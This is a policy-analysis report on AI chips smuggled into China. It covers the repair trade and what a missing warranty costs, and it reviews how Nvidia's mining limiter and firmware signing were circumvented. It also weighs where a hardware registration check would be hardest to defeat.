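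Smuggling grew from about 169,000 chips in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, and around half of the 2025 total were Blackwell chips. Nvidia's refusal to support smuggled chips did not stop the trade, but it may have kept it smaller. Tighter export controls were also increasing demand at the same time.

Owners range from small laboratories to operators of whole data centres. A Reuters review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers (carried by LexisNexis) found H200s reaching Chinese buyers through the grey market, and a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University advertises a laboratory with eight of them. An investor whom the Chinese business magazine Caijing calls Lin Qian built a data centre in Guizhou province with friends (财经杂志's *倒卖B300*). Lin said it had about 512 H200 servers, 64 B300 servers and 128 H100 servers, which comes to 5,632 GPUs at eight per server. The founders rent all of them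 to one large internet company, and Lin said the site was running at full load.

The B300s and H100s in Guizhou could not have entered China legally, so Nvidia presumably does not support them. Lin's only regret was not buying more Nvidia servers while they were cheap. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that smuggled clusters are a "losing proposition", but it is one owner's account and does not cover breakdowns. Owners whose smuggled clusters failed would also have little reason to talk to a reporter.

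### The repair trade

In July 2025, Reuters found about a dozen small companies in China repairing Nvidia's AI chips, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*. Buying, selling and repairing the chips is legal there, so the shops can advertise. One in Shenzhen had repaired gaming cards for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. It was soon handling up to 500 a month and had a test room for 256 servers, where it could reproduce a customer's data centre to test repaired GPUs under load. A second firm moved from renting out GPUs to repairing them and could handle up to 200 a month.

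The first company charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU, depending on the fault. The second charged about 10% of the GPU's original price, or $3,000 for a $30,000 chip. The companies tested software, repaired fans and circuit boards, diagnosed memory faults and replaced broken parts.

The parts can come from other broken GPUs. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), based on a long reporting trip through Hong Kong, Taiwan and mainland China, describes independent shops that salvage components from the dead circuit boards of banned GPUs. Some modify cards by hand to hold more memory than any version Nvidia sells. One person the reporters met saw it as routine to desolder a GPU and give it new solder balls, the tiny contacts that connect the chip to its board.

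A spare part, unlike a driver, can serve only one owner, but salvage partly makes up for this. Every GPU that fails beyond repair becomes a source of parts for others, so the supply grows as the chips age. But an H100's memory sits beside the processor inside one package, so a shop can't replace a bad memory chip as it would on a gaming card. If the processor fails, the owner needs another GPU.

Lee and Li report in *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels* that Chinese sellers have advertised smuggled GPUs on social media since May 2025, offering testing and after-sales support. Some testing happens before the hardware arrives. An employee of a chip services company told Caijing that servers ordered through Nvidia's distributors are switched on in a third country before being shipped through places such as Hong Kong. Buyers should therefore receive fewer machines that never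 worked.

Dealers in this market often break contracts, so buyers can hardly rely on after-sales promises, such as replacing a GPU that fails two years later. Caijing gives the example of a dealer who agrees to supply a B300 server for 7 million yuan and finds when it arrives that others would pay 13 million. The dealer can refuse to deliver, pay the buyer a 30% penalty of 2.1 million yuan, and still make 3.9 million more by selling to someone else.

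### What the missing warranty costs

The value of a warranty depends on how often chips fail, and the published figures differ enormously because they count different things.

The best-known log, in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), records 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and GPU memory another 72, which together equal about nine interruptions a year for every 100 GPUs. A GPU can stop a training run and then work again after a reset, so an interruption doesn't necessarily mean a dead chip. The American research centre mentioned earlier replaced only about 0.45% of its GPUs a year, a twentieth of Meta's interruption rate. That is fewer than five GPUs a year, so one bad batch could change the rate a lot.

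Reuters' sources in China, some of whom repair chips for a living, gave a much higher figure. They said an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance, which implies a repair rate of 20% to 50% a year. Some of the chips they were talking about had run around the clock for years.

The shops' volumes provide a rough check. The two Shenzhen firms together could repair 8,400 chips a year. Epoch's estimates suggest that smugglers had brought in about 310,000 by the middle of 2025, so the two firms could have repaired almost 3% of them annually. If all dozen firms averaged 350 repairs a month, the share would be 16%. The true rate for smuggled chips could be lower, because the shops may not run at capacity and they also repair A100s that Chinese companies bought legally before the ban. Even so, a trade of this size suggests that far more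 than 0.45% of the chips need some kind of repair each year.

The table shows what each rate would cost the owner of a $30,000 GPU over a three-year warranty period. The low estimate assumes a shop can fix every fault for $2,800, and the high estimate assumes every fault means buying a new GPU.

| Evidence | Faults a year | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs replaced at the American research centre | 0.45% | $38 (0.1% of price) | $405 (1.35%) |
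| Repair capacity of the two Shenzhen firms | 3% | $252 (0.8%) | $2,700 (9%) |
| GPU-related interruptions in Meta's log | 9% | $756 (2.5%) | $8,100 (27%) |
| One repair every five years | 20% | $1,680 (5.6%) | $18,000 (60%) |

The largest numbers overstate the value of a warranty because they treat every interruption or repairable fault as the loss of a whole GPU. It makes more sense to multiply the replacement rate by the replacement price, which gives 1.35%, and the repair rate by the repair fee, which gives 5.6%. On this evidence, a three-year warranty is worth between 1% and 7% of the GPU's price. If chips needed a repair every two years, repair fees alone would come to 14%.

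The earlier example assumed that parts and repair were worth 10% of the price and that an unregistered owner could recover 40% of this. Owners who use the Chinese shops recover much more when the fault can be fixed. Repairing a GPU for $2,800 instead of buying a new one for $30,000 saves 91% of the loss, so r is about 0.9. If nobody can repair the GPU, the owner recovers only what the parts are worth, and r is close to zero.

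Waiting for a repair can cost more than the repair. If a GPU's work sells for $15,000 a year, as assumed earlier, a fault that stops an eight-GPU server for two weeks costs the owner about $4,600 in sales. Nvidia normally ships a replacement by the next business day. A large owner in China can instead use spare GPUs while others are being repaired. If each of 1,000 GPUs needs one repair every five years and each repair takes two weeks, about eight would be at the shop at any time. Eight spares would add less than 1% to the cost of the cluster.

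Rising replacement prices in China make a warranty worth more. At the end of 2025, a smuggled H200 cost about 219,000 yuan ($31,000) as part of an eight-GPU module, close to the figure in the table. By December 2026, a B300 server in China cost about $3 million, or $375,000 per GPU. At the research centre's replacement rate, three years of warranty on that GPU would be worth about $5,000. That is 1.35% of the December price, but 4% of what the owner would have paid per GPU in April, when the same server cost about $1 million.

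### What the prices show

The factory price of a B300 server is about $550,000, according to Caijing, which also collected asking prices in Shenzhen from April to October 2026. The November price comes from *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026), and the December price comes from the South China Morning Post, as cited in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026).

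| Date in 2026 | Price of a B300 server in China | Compared with the US price |
|---|---|---|
| April | 5.5 to 7 million yuan | 1.4 to 1.8 times |
| September | Over 15 million yuan | About 4 times |
| 10 October | At least 17 million yuan | About 4.6 times |
| Late November | Up to $3.4 million | 5 to 6 times |
| Early December | $3 million | About 5.5 times |

Buyers who pay five times the normal price for an unsupported server may still care about support. Nvidia's support for smuggled servers did not change between April and December, but the supply of servers did. Reuters' sources attributed the spring price increase to a crackdown that was shrinking the black market and to strong demand from Chinese technology companies (The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*).

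*US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that after the US rule on remote access took effect on 19 November, sellers offered thousands of B300s that had been meant for data centres serving Chinese customers. The rent for a B300 in the United States fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November. In China it rose by almost 10% in about two weeks, and a Shenzhen reseller said that no B300 servers were left to buy. Because the chips were becoming scarcer in China while they became easier to get in the United States, most of the price difference reflects the difficulty of moving them across the border.

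Such prices could easily include a discount for missing support. If a B300 server with full support would sell for $3.3 million in Shenzhen, buyers who pay $3 million for one without it value support at $300,000, more than half the server's US price. Nobody can observe the price with support, because selling that server there would be illegal.

The H200 allows a fairer comparison, since the US government approved its export to China in December 2025. Nvidia expected to charge about 1.5 million yuan for an eight-chip module, while dealers wanted over 1.75 million for a smuggled one, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025). If both had been available, buyers would have had good reason to choose the official module, which was cheaper and presumably came with a warranty. But Chinese customs then held the official chips at the border. Tom's Hardware's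 *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* describes buyers with "urgent need" turning to resellers, whose servers cost 50% more than the official list price. Those buyers preferred a chip now to a supported one at an unknown date. We can't tell from these prices how much more they would have paid for support on a chip they could have immediately.

The prices do show that refusing support can do little to deter smugglers. Someone who buys a server for $550,000 and sells it for $3 million has $2.45 million to cover bribes, shipping, middlemen and profit. Lack of support would have to cut what buyers will pay by 82% to eliminate that margin. At April's price of $1 million, a 45% cut would have been enough. A missing warranty is worth only 1% to 7%, so it reduces the smuggler's profit slightly. It would matter more if chips became easier to get and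 the premium shrank.

### Systems that fill a whole rack

Almost all of this evidence concerns servers with eight GPUs, which a buyer can install in many ordinary data centres. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 NVL72 systems instead each connect 72 GPUs through their own switches in a single liquid-cooled rack, so that the GPUs work almost like one very large GPU. Nvidia may have been referring to these systems when it said that growing size and complexity made diversion a recipe for failure.

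Such a rack is probably harder to run without the vendor. The owner needs pumps, clean coolant and a way to detect leaks, and has to keep compatible firmware on the GPUs and the switches between them. A fault can also cost more. At the $15,000 a year per GPU assumed earlier, a stopped eight-GPU server loses about $330 a day, and a rack that stops completely loses almost $3,000. Testing in a third country also helps less, because if a smuggler then takes the rack apart for shipping, the buyer has to reconnect the coolant lines and cables and test everything again.

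There is little direct evidence. An unverified report in December 2025 alleged that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was training models on Blackwell hardware that smugglers had dismantled in data centres abroad and carried into China. Nvidia called the claim "far-fetched" (Alleyne, 2025, *Nvidia Denies ‘Far-Fetched’ Claims as Chip-Smuggling Allegations Target China’s DeepSeek*). Tom's Hardware wrote in July 2026 that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on "potentially smuggled" Blackwell GPUs. If that is right, a company can train a leading model on Blackwell chips without Nvidia's support, but those chips could have been in ordinary servers.

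When B300 servers ran out in Shenzhen, resellers steered customers to H200s, H100s and even A100s, all older chips that come in ordinary servers. This is consistent with the idea that few people there want to run a smuggled rack, but a rack is also harder to hide and ship than a single server, so buyers may have had none to choose from. Chinese engineers have experience with large systems such as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of Huawei's own accelerators. They would still have to learn Nvidia's design without help from its engineers, and find replacements for switches and cooling parts that an eight-GPU server doesn't use. The two repair firms that spoke to Reuters in 2025 said they mostly fixed H100s, along with A100s and various other chips.

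## The mining limiter on Nvidia's gaming cards

Owners of smuggled GPUs in China have to arrange their own repairs, but Nvidia has built nothing into the chips to stop them from computing. In 2021, it did build a limiter into some gaming cards to halve their speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Some miners regained most of that speed within three weeks, and almost all of them could do so by May 2022.

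Miners earned new Ethereum coins by repeating one kind of calculation, called hashing, as many times a second as possible. Graphics cards did this well, and during the boom of early 2021 miners bought so many that gamers struggled to find one. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (2021), Nvidia's Matt Wuebbling announced that the driver for a new card, the RTX 3060, would detect specific features of Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about 50%. At the same time, Nvidia launched a separate line of cards for miners, called CMP.

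Nvidia said the limiter was "not just a driver thing". According to a company spokesperson quoted by TechPowerUp (2021), the driver, the chip and the card's firmware performed a "secure handshake" that prevented anyone from removing the limiter. Nvidia also said it was not slowing down GPUs it had already sold, as PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* reported. Buyers of the RTX 3060 could therefore know about the restriction before they paid. Petrie's licensing update would add a restriction to chips that people already own, and the mining limiter is no evidence of how those owners would react.

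### Fourteen months of the limiter

The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021. In mid-March Nvidia gave developers and Windows testers driver version 470.05, which lacked part of the limiter. Mining speed on the RTX 3060 rose from 25 million hashes a second to between 45 and 50 million, according to Notebookcheck. Nvidia withdrew the driver, saying it had included internal development code by mistake.

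Nvidia withdrew the driver too late, because anyone who already had a copy could keep using it and pass it on. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explained that the card accepted the driver because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature, and that the driver had no expiry date. Every earlier driver for the RTX 3060 had contained the full limiter, so this was the first version that miners had any reason to keep. The damage was limited because the driver ran only on Windows, while most industrial miners used Linux, and because some of Nvidia's other checks still worked.

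Nvidia repaired the limiter in May by releasing new cards. It began shipping a revised RTX 3060 in the middle of the month and added the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards at the end of it. Smith's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070* (2021) reports that the firmware on these cards did not work with drivers from before the limiter. The oldest driver that worked with the three newly limited models was version 466.71. The mistaken driver, 470.05, came out earlier but has a higher number, so a simple comparison of version numbers would have let it through. Nvidia published few technical details, and it is unclear how the new firmware blocked that driver.

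Nvidia labelled the three newly limited models "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that cards people had already bought would keep their full speed. Smith thought the label was probably legally necessary because Nvidia had previously sold the same models without a limit.

The revised limiter held for about three months. On 15 August, TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) reported that a new version of the mining program NBMiner could reach 68% to 70% of a card's unrestricted speed. NiceHash, a mining software company, announced a similar improvement the same month. Mining speeds stayed at about that level for almost nine months.

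On 7 May 2022, NiceHash announced that its software could restore full speed on most of the limited cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022) reported independent confirmation. The exceptions were the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, which had a third version of the limiter. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reports that NiceHash also got those two cards to 90% of full speed.

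| Cards | Limit in force from | Speed miners recovered | Time it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| First RTX 3060s | 25 February 2021 | 90% to 100%, on Windows | Under 3 weeks |
| Revised cards | Mid to late May 2021 | 68% to 70% | About 3 months |
| Revised cards | Mid to late May 2021 | 100% | Just under a year |

Nvidia still benefited from the limiter, which kept revised cards below full mining speed for almost a year. Full speed returned when the boom was already fading, about four months before Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining in September 2022. A year-long restriction could also be useful on AI chips, because owners of a new generation lose most from missing software improvements in roughly its first year. But export regulators usually want to keep a chip out of the wrong hands for longer.

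### The theft of Nvidia's files

Hackers broke into Nvidia between the partial and the full recovery. The company learned of the intrusion on 23 February 2022 and confirmed that the attackers had taken employee credentials and proprietary information, according to IT Pro's *Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers make additional demands*. A group called Lapsus$ said it had a terabyte of files, including source code for the limiter.

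Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members, mainly in Britain and Brazil, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), a US government study. Some were teenagers, and the board received no evidence that any state supported the group.

Lapsus$ said it wanted to help gamers and miners. It demanded that Nvidia remove the limiter and, when Nvidia refused, leaked the credentials of more than 71,000 employees, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials*. It then demanded that Nvidia permanently make its drivers open source. The group also offered to sell a program that bypassed the limiter. TechSpot's *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm* reports that another supposed unlocker had turned out to contain malware a week earlier.

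It is unclear whether the stolen files helped NiceHash, which announced that it had restored full mining speed ten weeks after the theft. The company kept its method secret, presumably so that Nvidia could not block it, according to Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*. Miners had already reached 70% of full speed without stolen files six months before the break-in.

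The leak did more obvious damage to Nvidia's code-signing system. It included two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign drivers and other programs. They had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted expired certificates for drivers, and criminals soon used them to sign malware, as HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* reports. There is no sign that the thieves got the keys for signing GPU firmware, which would have been far more serious.

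### Why the limiter failed

Nvidia had to slow down Ethereum mining without slowing down other programs. Ethereum mining was unusually easy to detect because it consists almost entirely of reading from random places in memory, which few games or other programs do. Smith never saw the limiter slow down anything else on an RTX 3060. But the check depended on how a program behaved, and developers of mining programs could change that behaviour and measure the result as often as they liked.

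A limiter for AI would be harder to design than one for mining, because training a dangerous model and training a harmless one use largely the same arithmetic. A check based only on the chip's operations would either miss some forbidden work or slow down legitimate customers' work.

Nvidia left the limiter out of only one signed release, the March driver, but that gave owners of the first RTX 3060s a permanent way around it. Miners had no reason to install a newer driver, because they didn't need the latest support for games.

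Miners also had a lot to gain from removing the limiter. The RTX 3060 had a list price of $329, according to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*. Smith estimated that an unrestricted card could make about $5 a day in profit, enough to pay for itself in 66 days. If the limiter took half of that, removing it was worth roughly $900 a year, or 2.8 times the price of the card. This assumes that the price of Ethereum stayed the same and that profit fell in proportion to mining speed. Broekhuijsen, in *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7*, put earnings at up to $7 a day even with the limiter in place.

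The partial recovery in August, to 70% of full speed, also saved miners money. At the list price, a miner paid $13.20 per million hashes a second on a limited RTX 3060 and $6.60 on an unrestricted one. The recovery cut the limited card's cost to $9.40. One program could give that saving to everyone who downloaded it, so even a small fee or commission could pay for a lot of skilled work.

### What would be different on a data-centre chip

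A registration check avoids the first of these problems. A licensing system like Petrie's does not examine what the chip is computing, so the owner cannot change the result of the check by rewriting the AI program.

Rollback protection would limit the damage from a mistake like the March driver, but only on chips whose owners installed the next update. Nvidia could not make people who already owned its gaming cards install one. A regulator could withhold licences from chips on the faulty version, but this would have no effect if the fault disabled the licence check.

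Licensing also creates more keys to steal. Someone with the regulator's private key could issue valid licences for any chip, and someone with the maker's could sign firmware that has no licence check. Petrie suggests that each licence might need signatures from several regulators, so that stealing one regulator's key would not be enough. Petrie also notes that an owner could get one of the maker's employees to insert a back door. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Lapsus$ advertised publicly for insiders at the companies it wanted to attack.

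Skilled hobbyists have defeated Nvidia's firmware checks on gaming cards. The signature checks Nvidia introduced with its GeForce 900 series almost ended firmware modification for years. In August 2023, TechPowerUp (2023) reported on two independently developed tools that could install almost any firmware on almost any GeForce card. Fully modified firmware worked only on cards up to the RTX 20 series, which was by then two generations old. On newer cards, the tools could install firmware that Nvidia had signed for another manufacturer's version of the card.

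There appears to be no public case of modified firmware running on an A100, H100 or B200. This is weak evidence that their firmware is secure, because Nvidia sells these chips ready to run at full speed and most owners have had little to gain by modifying the firmware. A licence check would give some owners a strong reason to try.

The nearest known case involves an Nvidia mining card from 2021, the CMP 170HX. It contains the same processor as the A100, but Nvidia disabled most of its memory and much of its computing power. King of Computer Media's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026) reports that Jon Pry, a researcher at Arizona State University, published a paper in June 2026 showing that a flaw in Nvidia's signed code allowed software to lift many of these limits without a stolen key. Nvidia had described the limits as permanent, and they had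 lasted about five years.

A user on Nvidia's developer forum rented eight of the unlocked cards the following month and posted measurements in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*. Each card did 12.6 trillion operations a second at 32-bit precision, against 0.39 trillion when locked. The cards ran on a recent Nvidia driver, so Nvidia's ordinary software did not reject them. Some limits remained. Arithmetic was 3.7 times slower with 8-bit whole numbers than with 16-bit numbers, whereas on an A100 it is twice as fast. The connection to the rest of the server carried only about one gigabyte a second.

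Once unlocked, a card sold with 8 or 10 gigabytes of memory may show 64 or 80, but Nvidia may have disabled some of that memory because it was faulty. According to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000*, 32 to 40 gigabytes is more realistic on many cards. Buyers still wanted them, and second-hand asking prices rose from $100–$200 to $1,200–$2,000.

The newer H100 and Blackwell GPUs also depend on signed security firmware to protect customers' data, and King of Computer Media reports that the Pry paper questions how far such firmware can be trusted. The paper shows that correct signatures and secret keys are not enough if the signed code contains a mistake, though it doesn't show that these GPUs have the same flaw. A licence check would rely on the same kind of code.

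Much more money would be at stake than in mining. At the $15,000 a year assumed earlier, an H100 earns about $41 a day, and a start-up check would eliminate all of that income. The owner of 1,000 blocked chips would lose $15 million a year, enough to employ the 25 engineers in the earlier example for more than three years.

The operator of a smuggled cluster would also have no reason to publish a successful bypass, so Nvidia might never learn that it had a flaw to fix. With the mining limiter, Nvidia could see from the news in August 2021 and May 2022 that miners had got past it, even if it didn't know how.

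## Open-source drivers for Nvidia hardware

Miners found ways around a restriction in Nvidia's driver. An owner could try to avoid such restrictions altogether by running a driver that Nvidia doesn't control. Parts of one exist. Anyone may legally change the piece of Nvidia's driver that runs inside Linux, and independent developers have written partial substitutes for some of the rest. But all of this software needs firmware that only Nvidia can sign.

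### From a program to the chip

To multiply two matrices, an AI program calls a CUDA library, which picks a suitable GPU kernel. The user-space driver, which runs on the server alongside ordinary programs, turns the request into commands for the GPU. The kernel driver runs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and gives the program access to the GPU and its memory. On the GPU, firmware manages clock speeds and temperature while the silicon does the arithmetic.

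| Layer | Open source on Nvidia's GPUs? | Who can supply a changed version |
|---|---|---|
| AI application or engine, such as vLLM | Often | Anyone |
| CUDA libraries and compiler | Mostly not | Nvidia, though others can write substitutes |
| User-space driver | No | Nvidia, though others can write substitutes |
| Kernel driver | Yes, since 2022 | Anyone |
| Firmware | No | Only Nvidia |
| Silicon | No | Nobody, once the chip exists |

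Nvidia's user-space driver is closed, but its GPUs accept correctly formatted commands from any program. The chip does, however, check the signature on firmware. On GPUs of the A100's generation, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, this check covers the firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), a separate processor on the GPU that does much of the work drivers used to do. An independent driver can load this firmware but can't substitute its own.

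GSP firmware comes inside the public driver download, so owners don't need the support entitlement that Nvidia requires for DGX firmware updates.

### Nouveau and the slow clocks

Volunteers began writing Nouveau, an open driver for Nvidia's GPUs, in 2007. They had no documentation from Nvidia, so they had to work out how the hardware behaved. One of the driver's jobs is reclocking, which means raising the GPU from its low starting speed to its full speed.

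In September 2014, Nvidia's Ritger (2014) told the Nouveau developers in *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security* that some functions of the company's new chips would work only with firmware signed by Nvidia. The list of functions was short, but Ritger expected it to grow. Nvidia took another 17 months to offer signed firmware that Nouveau could use. Nvidia engineer Courbot (2016) wrote in *GM200/GM204 signed firmware for Nouveau* that this first version covered graphics but not the processor that manages power. Without firmware for that processor, Nouveau could not raise the chips' clock speeds.

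The same thing happened with Nvidia's next generation. Herbst and Peres reported in *Nouveau* that Nvidia released the graphics firmware about a year after the cards and still had not provided the power-management firmware. They also said Nvidia had not answered their most important requests. The effect on speed was severe. In Phoronix's *Initial Benchmarks Of The "NVK" Open-Source NVIDIA Vulkan Driver*, Quake 2, a 1997 game, ran at under 30 frames a second, which Phoronix attributed to the long-standing reclocking problem.

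The Nouveau project still sees "little hope" of reclocking for three generations of GPUs, including Volta. The V100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2018, is a Volta GPU, and Nvidia has promised driver support for it only into 2028. Nvidia's own open kernel driver doesn't support Volta. When official support ends, V100 owners who want full speed will have to keep using the last closed Nvidia driver that supports the chip.

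### What Nvidia opened in 2022

In May 2022, Nvidia published the source code of its Linux kernel driver under the MIT and GPL open-source licences, but kept the user-space driver and CUDA closed. In *nouveau*, Dave Airlie, who maintains Linux's graphics code at Red Hat, explained the timing by saying that Nvidia had moved its "secrets" into the GSP firmware, so the code left in the kernel driver was no longer sensitive. Nvidia had therefore strengthened its control over the firmware before giving up control over the kernel driver.

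The open version was optional at first. Armstrong (2024), in *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules*, said that it performed as well as the closed version or better, and that Nvidia's installers would now choose it by default. Nvidia still offers a closed version for Hopper and some older generations, but Blackwell GPUs work only with the open one, so a company that runs B200s already uses an open kernel driver.

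The company can't mix parts from different releases, because Nvidia requires the kernel driver and the user-space driver to have the same version number. A volunteer's improved kernel driver would still need the matching closed files from Nvidia.

The GSP also helped Nouveau. Corbet (2023), in *A Nouveau graphics driver update*, reported that Nvidia let Linux distributors ship the GSP firmware, which finally allowed Nouveau to run newer GPUs at full speed. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* describes how the files for three GPU generations went into the public firmware collection that Linux systems use. But Nvidia does not document many of the firmware's functions and can change how they work between releases. Nouveau's developers therefore wrote their code for a single release and have to adapt it whenever they move to another.

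### Nova and NVK in 2026

Outside developers and Nvidia engineers are writing Nova, the intended successor to Nouveau's kernel driver, as part of Linux. It was still unfinished in 2026. *NVIDIA's Nova Driver Continues Being Built Up In Linux 7.2* (Larabel, 2026) described it in June as taking shape, and *Nova* (Krummrich and Hubbard, 2026) presented its status and remaining plans in October. The agenda of the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Nova GPU Workshop* included CUDA, in a session led by Hubbard, who works for Nvidia. Nova relies on the GSP firmware too, so finishing the driver would not remove Nvidia's control over that firmware.

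NVK is an open substitute for part of the user-space driver. It supports Vulkan, a standard interface that programs use mainly for graphics but also for general calculations. NVK improved quickly once low clock speeds no longer limited it. Corbet reports that a new compiler raised its speed from 20 frames a second to more than 1,000. But Phoronix's May 2026 comparison on workstation cards, *Nouveau vs. NVIDIA R595 Linux Driver For Workstation Graphics Performance*, still rated Nvidia's own software the best choice.

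NVK's developers have trouble getting hardware. According to Mesa's *NVK* documentation, support for a new generation can take up to a year because the developers have to wait for GPUs and for information from Nvidia. Blackwell support arrived in August 2025, about six months after the first Blackwell gaming cards went on sale. Ekstrand, who leads the project, recalled in *Nouveau/NVK Update* (2025) that getting those cards was a struggle. Ekstrand also wrote in *Mesa 25.2 brings new hardware support for Nouveau users* (2025) that Hopper should work in theory, but that most of the developers had no Hopper GPU to test it on. An owner who relied on NVK could therefore go without support in the early months of a generation, when software updates improve performance most.

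### AI without Nvidia's driver

In December 2023, Nouveau was not yet ready for general computing. By July 2025, Airlie was using NVK to run Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on two Nvidia cards. NVK had just gained basic access to the part of the GPU that multiplies matrices. Airlie's *ramalama/mesa* (2025) says NVK still needed another matrix feature and "a truckload of compiler optimisations" to catch up with Nvidia's driver.

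The American company Tiny Corp develops tinygrad, an open-source program that runs AI models on many kinds of chips. Its documentation, *Runtimes*, lists one option for Nvidia GPUs that uses CUDA and another, called NV, that is separate from CUDA. Nvidia offers no current driver for Apple's Macs, but Tiny Corp has written one that lets them use Nvidia cards. Notebookcheck describes a test in which an RTX 5090, a Blackwell gaming card, worked with a Mac Mini, although the software limited its performance. Users of the driver still depend partly on Nvidia, because the installation steps in tinygrad's *TinyGPU* include Nvidia's compiler.

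Tiny Corp's best-known change to Nvidia's software was much smaller, and let gaming cards read and write each other's memory directly. GPUs that share a model have to exchange results constantly. Nvidia's professional cards can do this directly, but its driver blocks direct transfers between gaming cards, so their data has to pass through the server's main memory. *Patching NVIDIA's driver and vLLM to enable P2P on consumer GPUs* (2026) says that the hardware is capable of direct transfers and that Nvidia blocks them only to sell more professional cards. By April 2024 Tiny Corp had published a modified copy of Nvidia's open kernel driver that allowed them, and other developers later maintained their own version.

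The benefit varies. One user of tinygrad's *open-gpu-kernel-modules* measured about 40 gigabytes a second, compared with more than 50 in the published example. In *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2*, another user found that direct transfers raised the output of two RTX 5090s running vLLM by only 2.7% on average. This result came from a single run, so some of the gain could be chance.

All of these tests used gaming or workstation cards. They show that independent programmers can get AI models running on Nvidia hardware, but running one small model is far easier than keeping a cluster of H100s fully used. The owner of such a cluster would probably lose a lot of speed by leaving CUDA, and would switch only if Nvidia made its own software unusable.

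### Where a registration check would hold

Nvidia used its kernel driver to block direct transfers, and outsiders removed the block within two years of getting the source code. It used signed firmware to restrict reclocking, and after 12 years Nouveau's developers still have no way around that on the affected cards. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because few people had much to gain from fixing Nouveau when Nvidia's own driver was free and fast. Signed code can also fail, as it did on the CMP 170HX. But the difference is large enough to suggest that a registration check would last longer in signed firmware than in the kernel driver.

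A registration check in the open kernel driver would achieve very little, because a programmer could remove it and share the result, as the MIT licence allows. Nvidia could stop publishing the source code of new releases, but the versions already public would stay public. The MIT licence has no clause that lets Nvidia end it, unlike the CUDA licence.

A check in the closed user-space driver would take more skill to defeat, but the GPU would not detect an altered or replaced driver. If Nvidia added such a check, NVK and tinygrad could become more useful to unregistered owners and might attract more developers as a result.

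The chip itself can enforce the condition only through the firmware, and even then Nvidia would have trouble adding the check to GPUs that owners already have. The driver loads the GSP firmware from a file each time the GPU starts, so an owner could decline the new release, as with Petrie's licensing update, and keep the last one without the check, along with the matching drivers. An owner who lost those files could easily find copies, since anyone can download the driver package and Linux distributors have shipped some of the firmware themselves.

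If the first firmware for a new generation of chips contained the check, however, there would be no earlier version to go back to, and independent developers would have no other firmware that the chips would accept.

Owners who stayed on old firmware could share the cost of maintaining the open kernel driver, which would include adapting it to new versions of Linux and fixing its security flaws. If this took ten engineers at $180,000 a year each, the annual cost would be $1.8 million, or less than $4 for each of the 466,000 smuggled chips in Epoch AI's central estimate. The recovered share for this layer is therefore close to 1, if owners who mostly want to stay hidden can organise well enough to pay for the work.

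However, the engineers could not fix faults in the firmware or add features to the closed user-space driver. An owner who needed a newer version of CUDA would eventually need a newer user-space driver, along with the kernel driver and firmware from the same release. The owner would then have to accept the check, go without the new version or find a way to break the firmware.

### AMD's more open drivers

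AMD has less software to withhold than Nvidia. Its driver, amdgpu, is part of the standard Linux kernel, according to the kernel's *GPU Driver Documentation*. Its compiler and most of its GPU kernels are also open source. AMD helped update the code for cards older than its open driver, according to Hackaday's *NVIDIA Releases Drivers With Openness Flavor* (2022), while Nvidia left owners of its older cards to choose between its closed driver and Nouveau. If AMD stopped supporting unregistered chips, other Linux developers could keep maintaining amdgpu for them.

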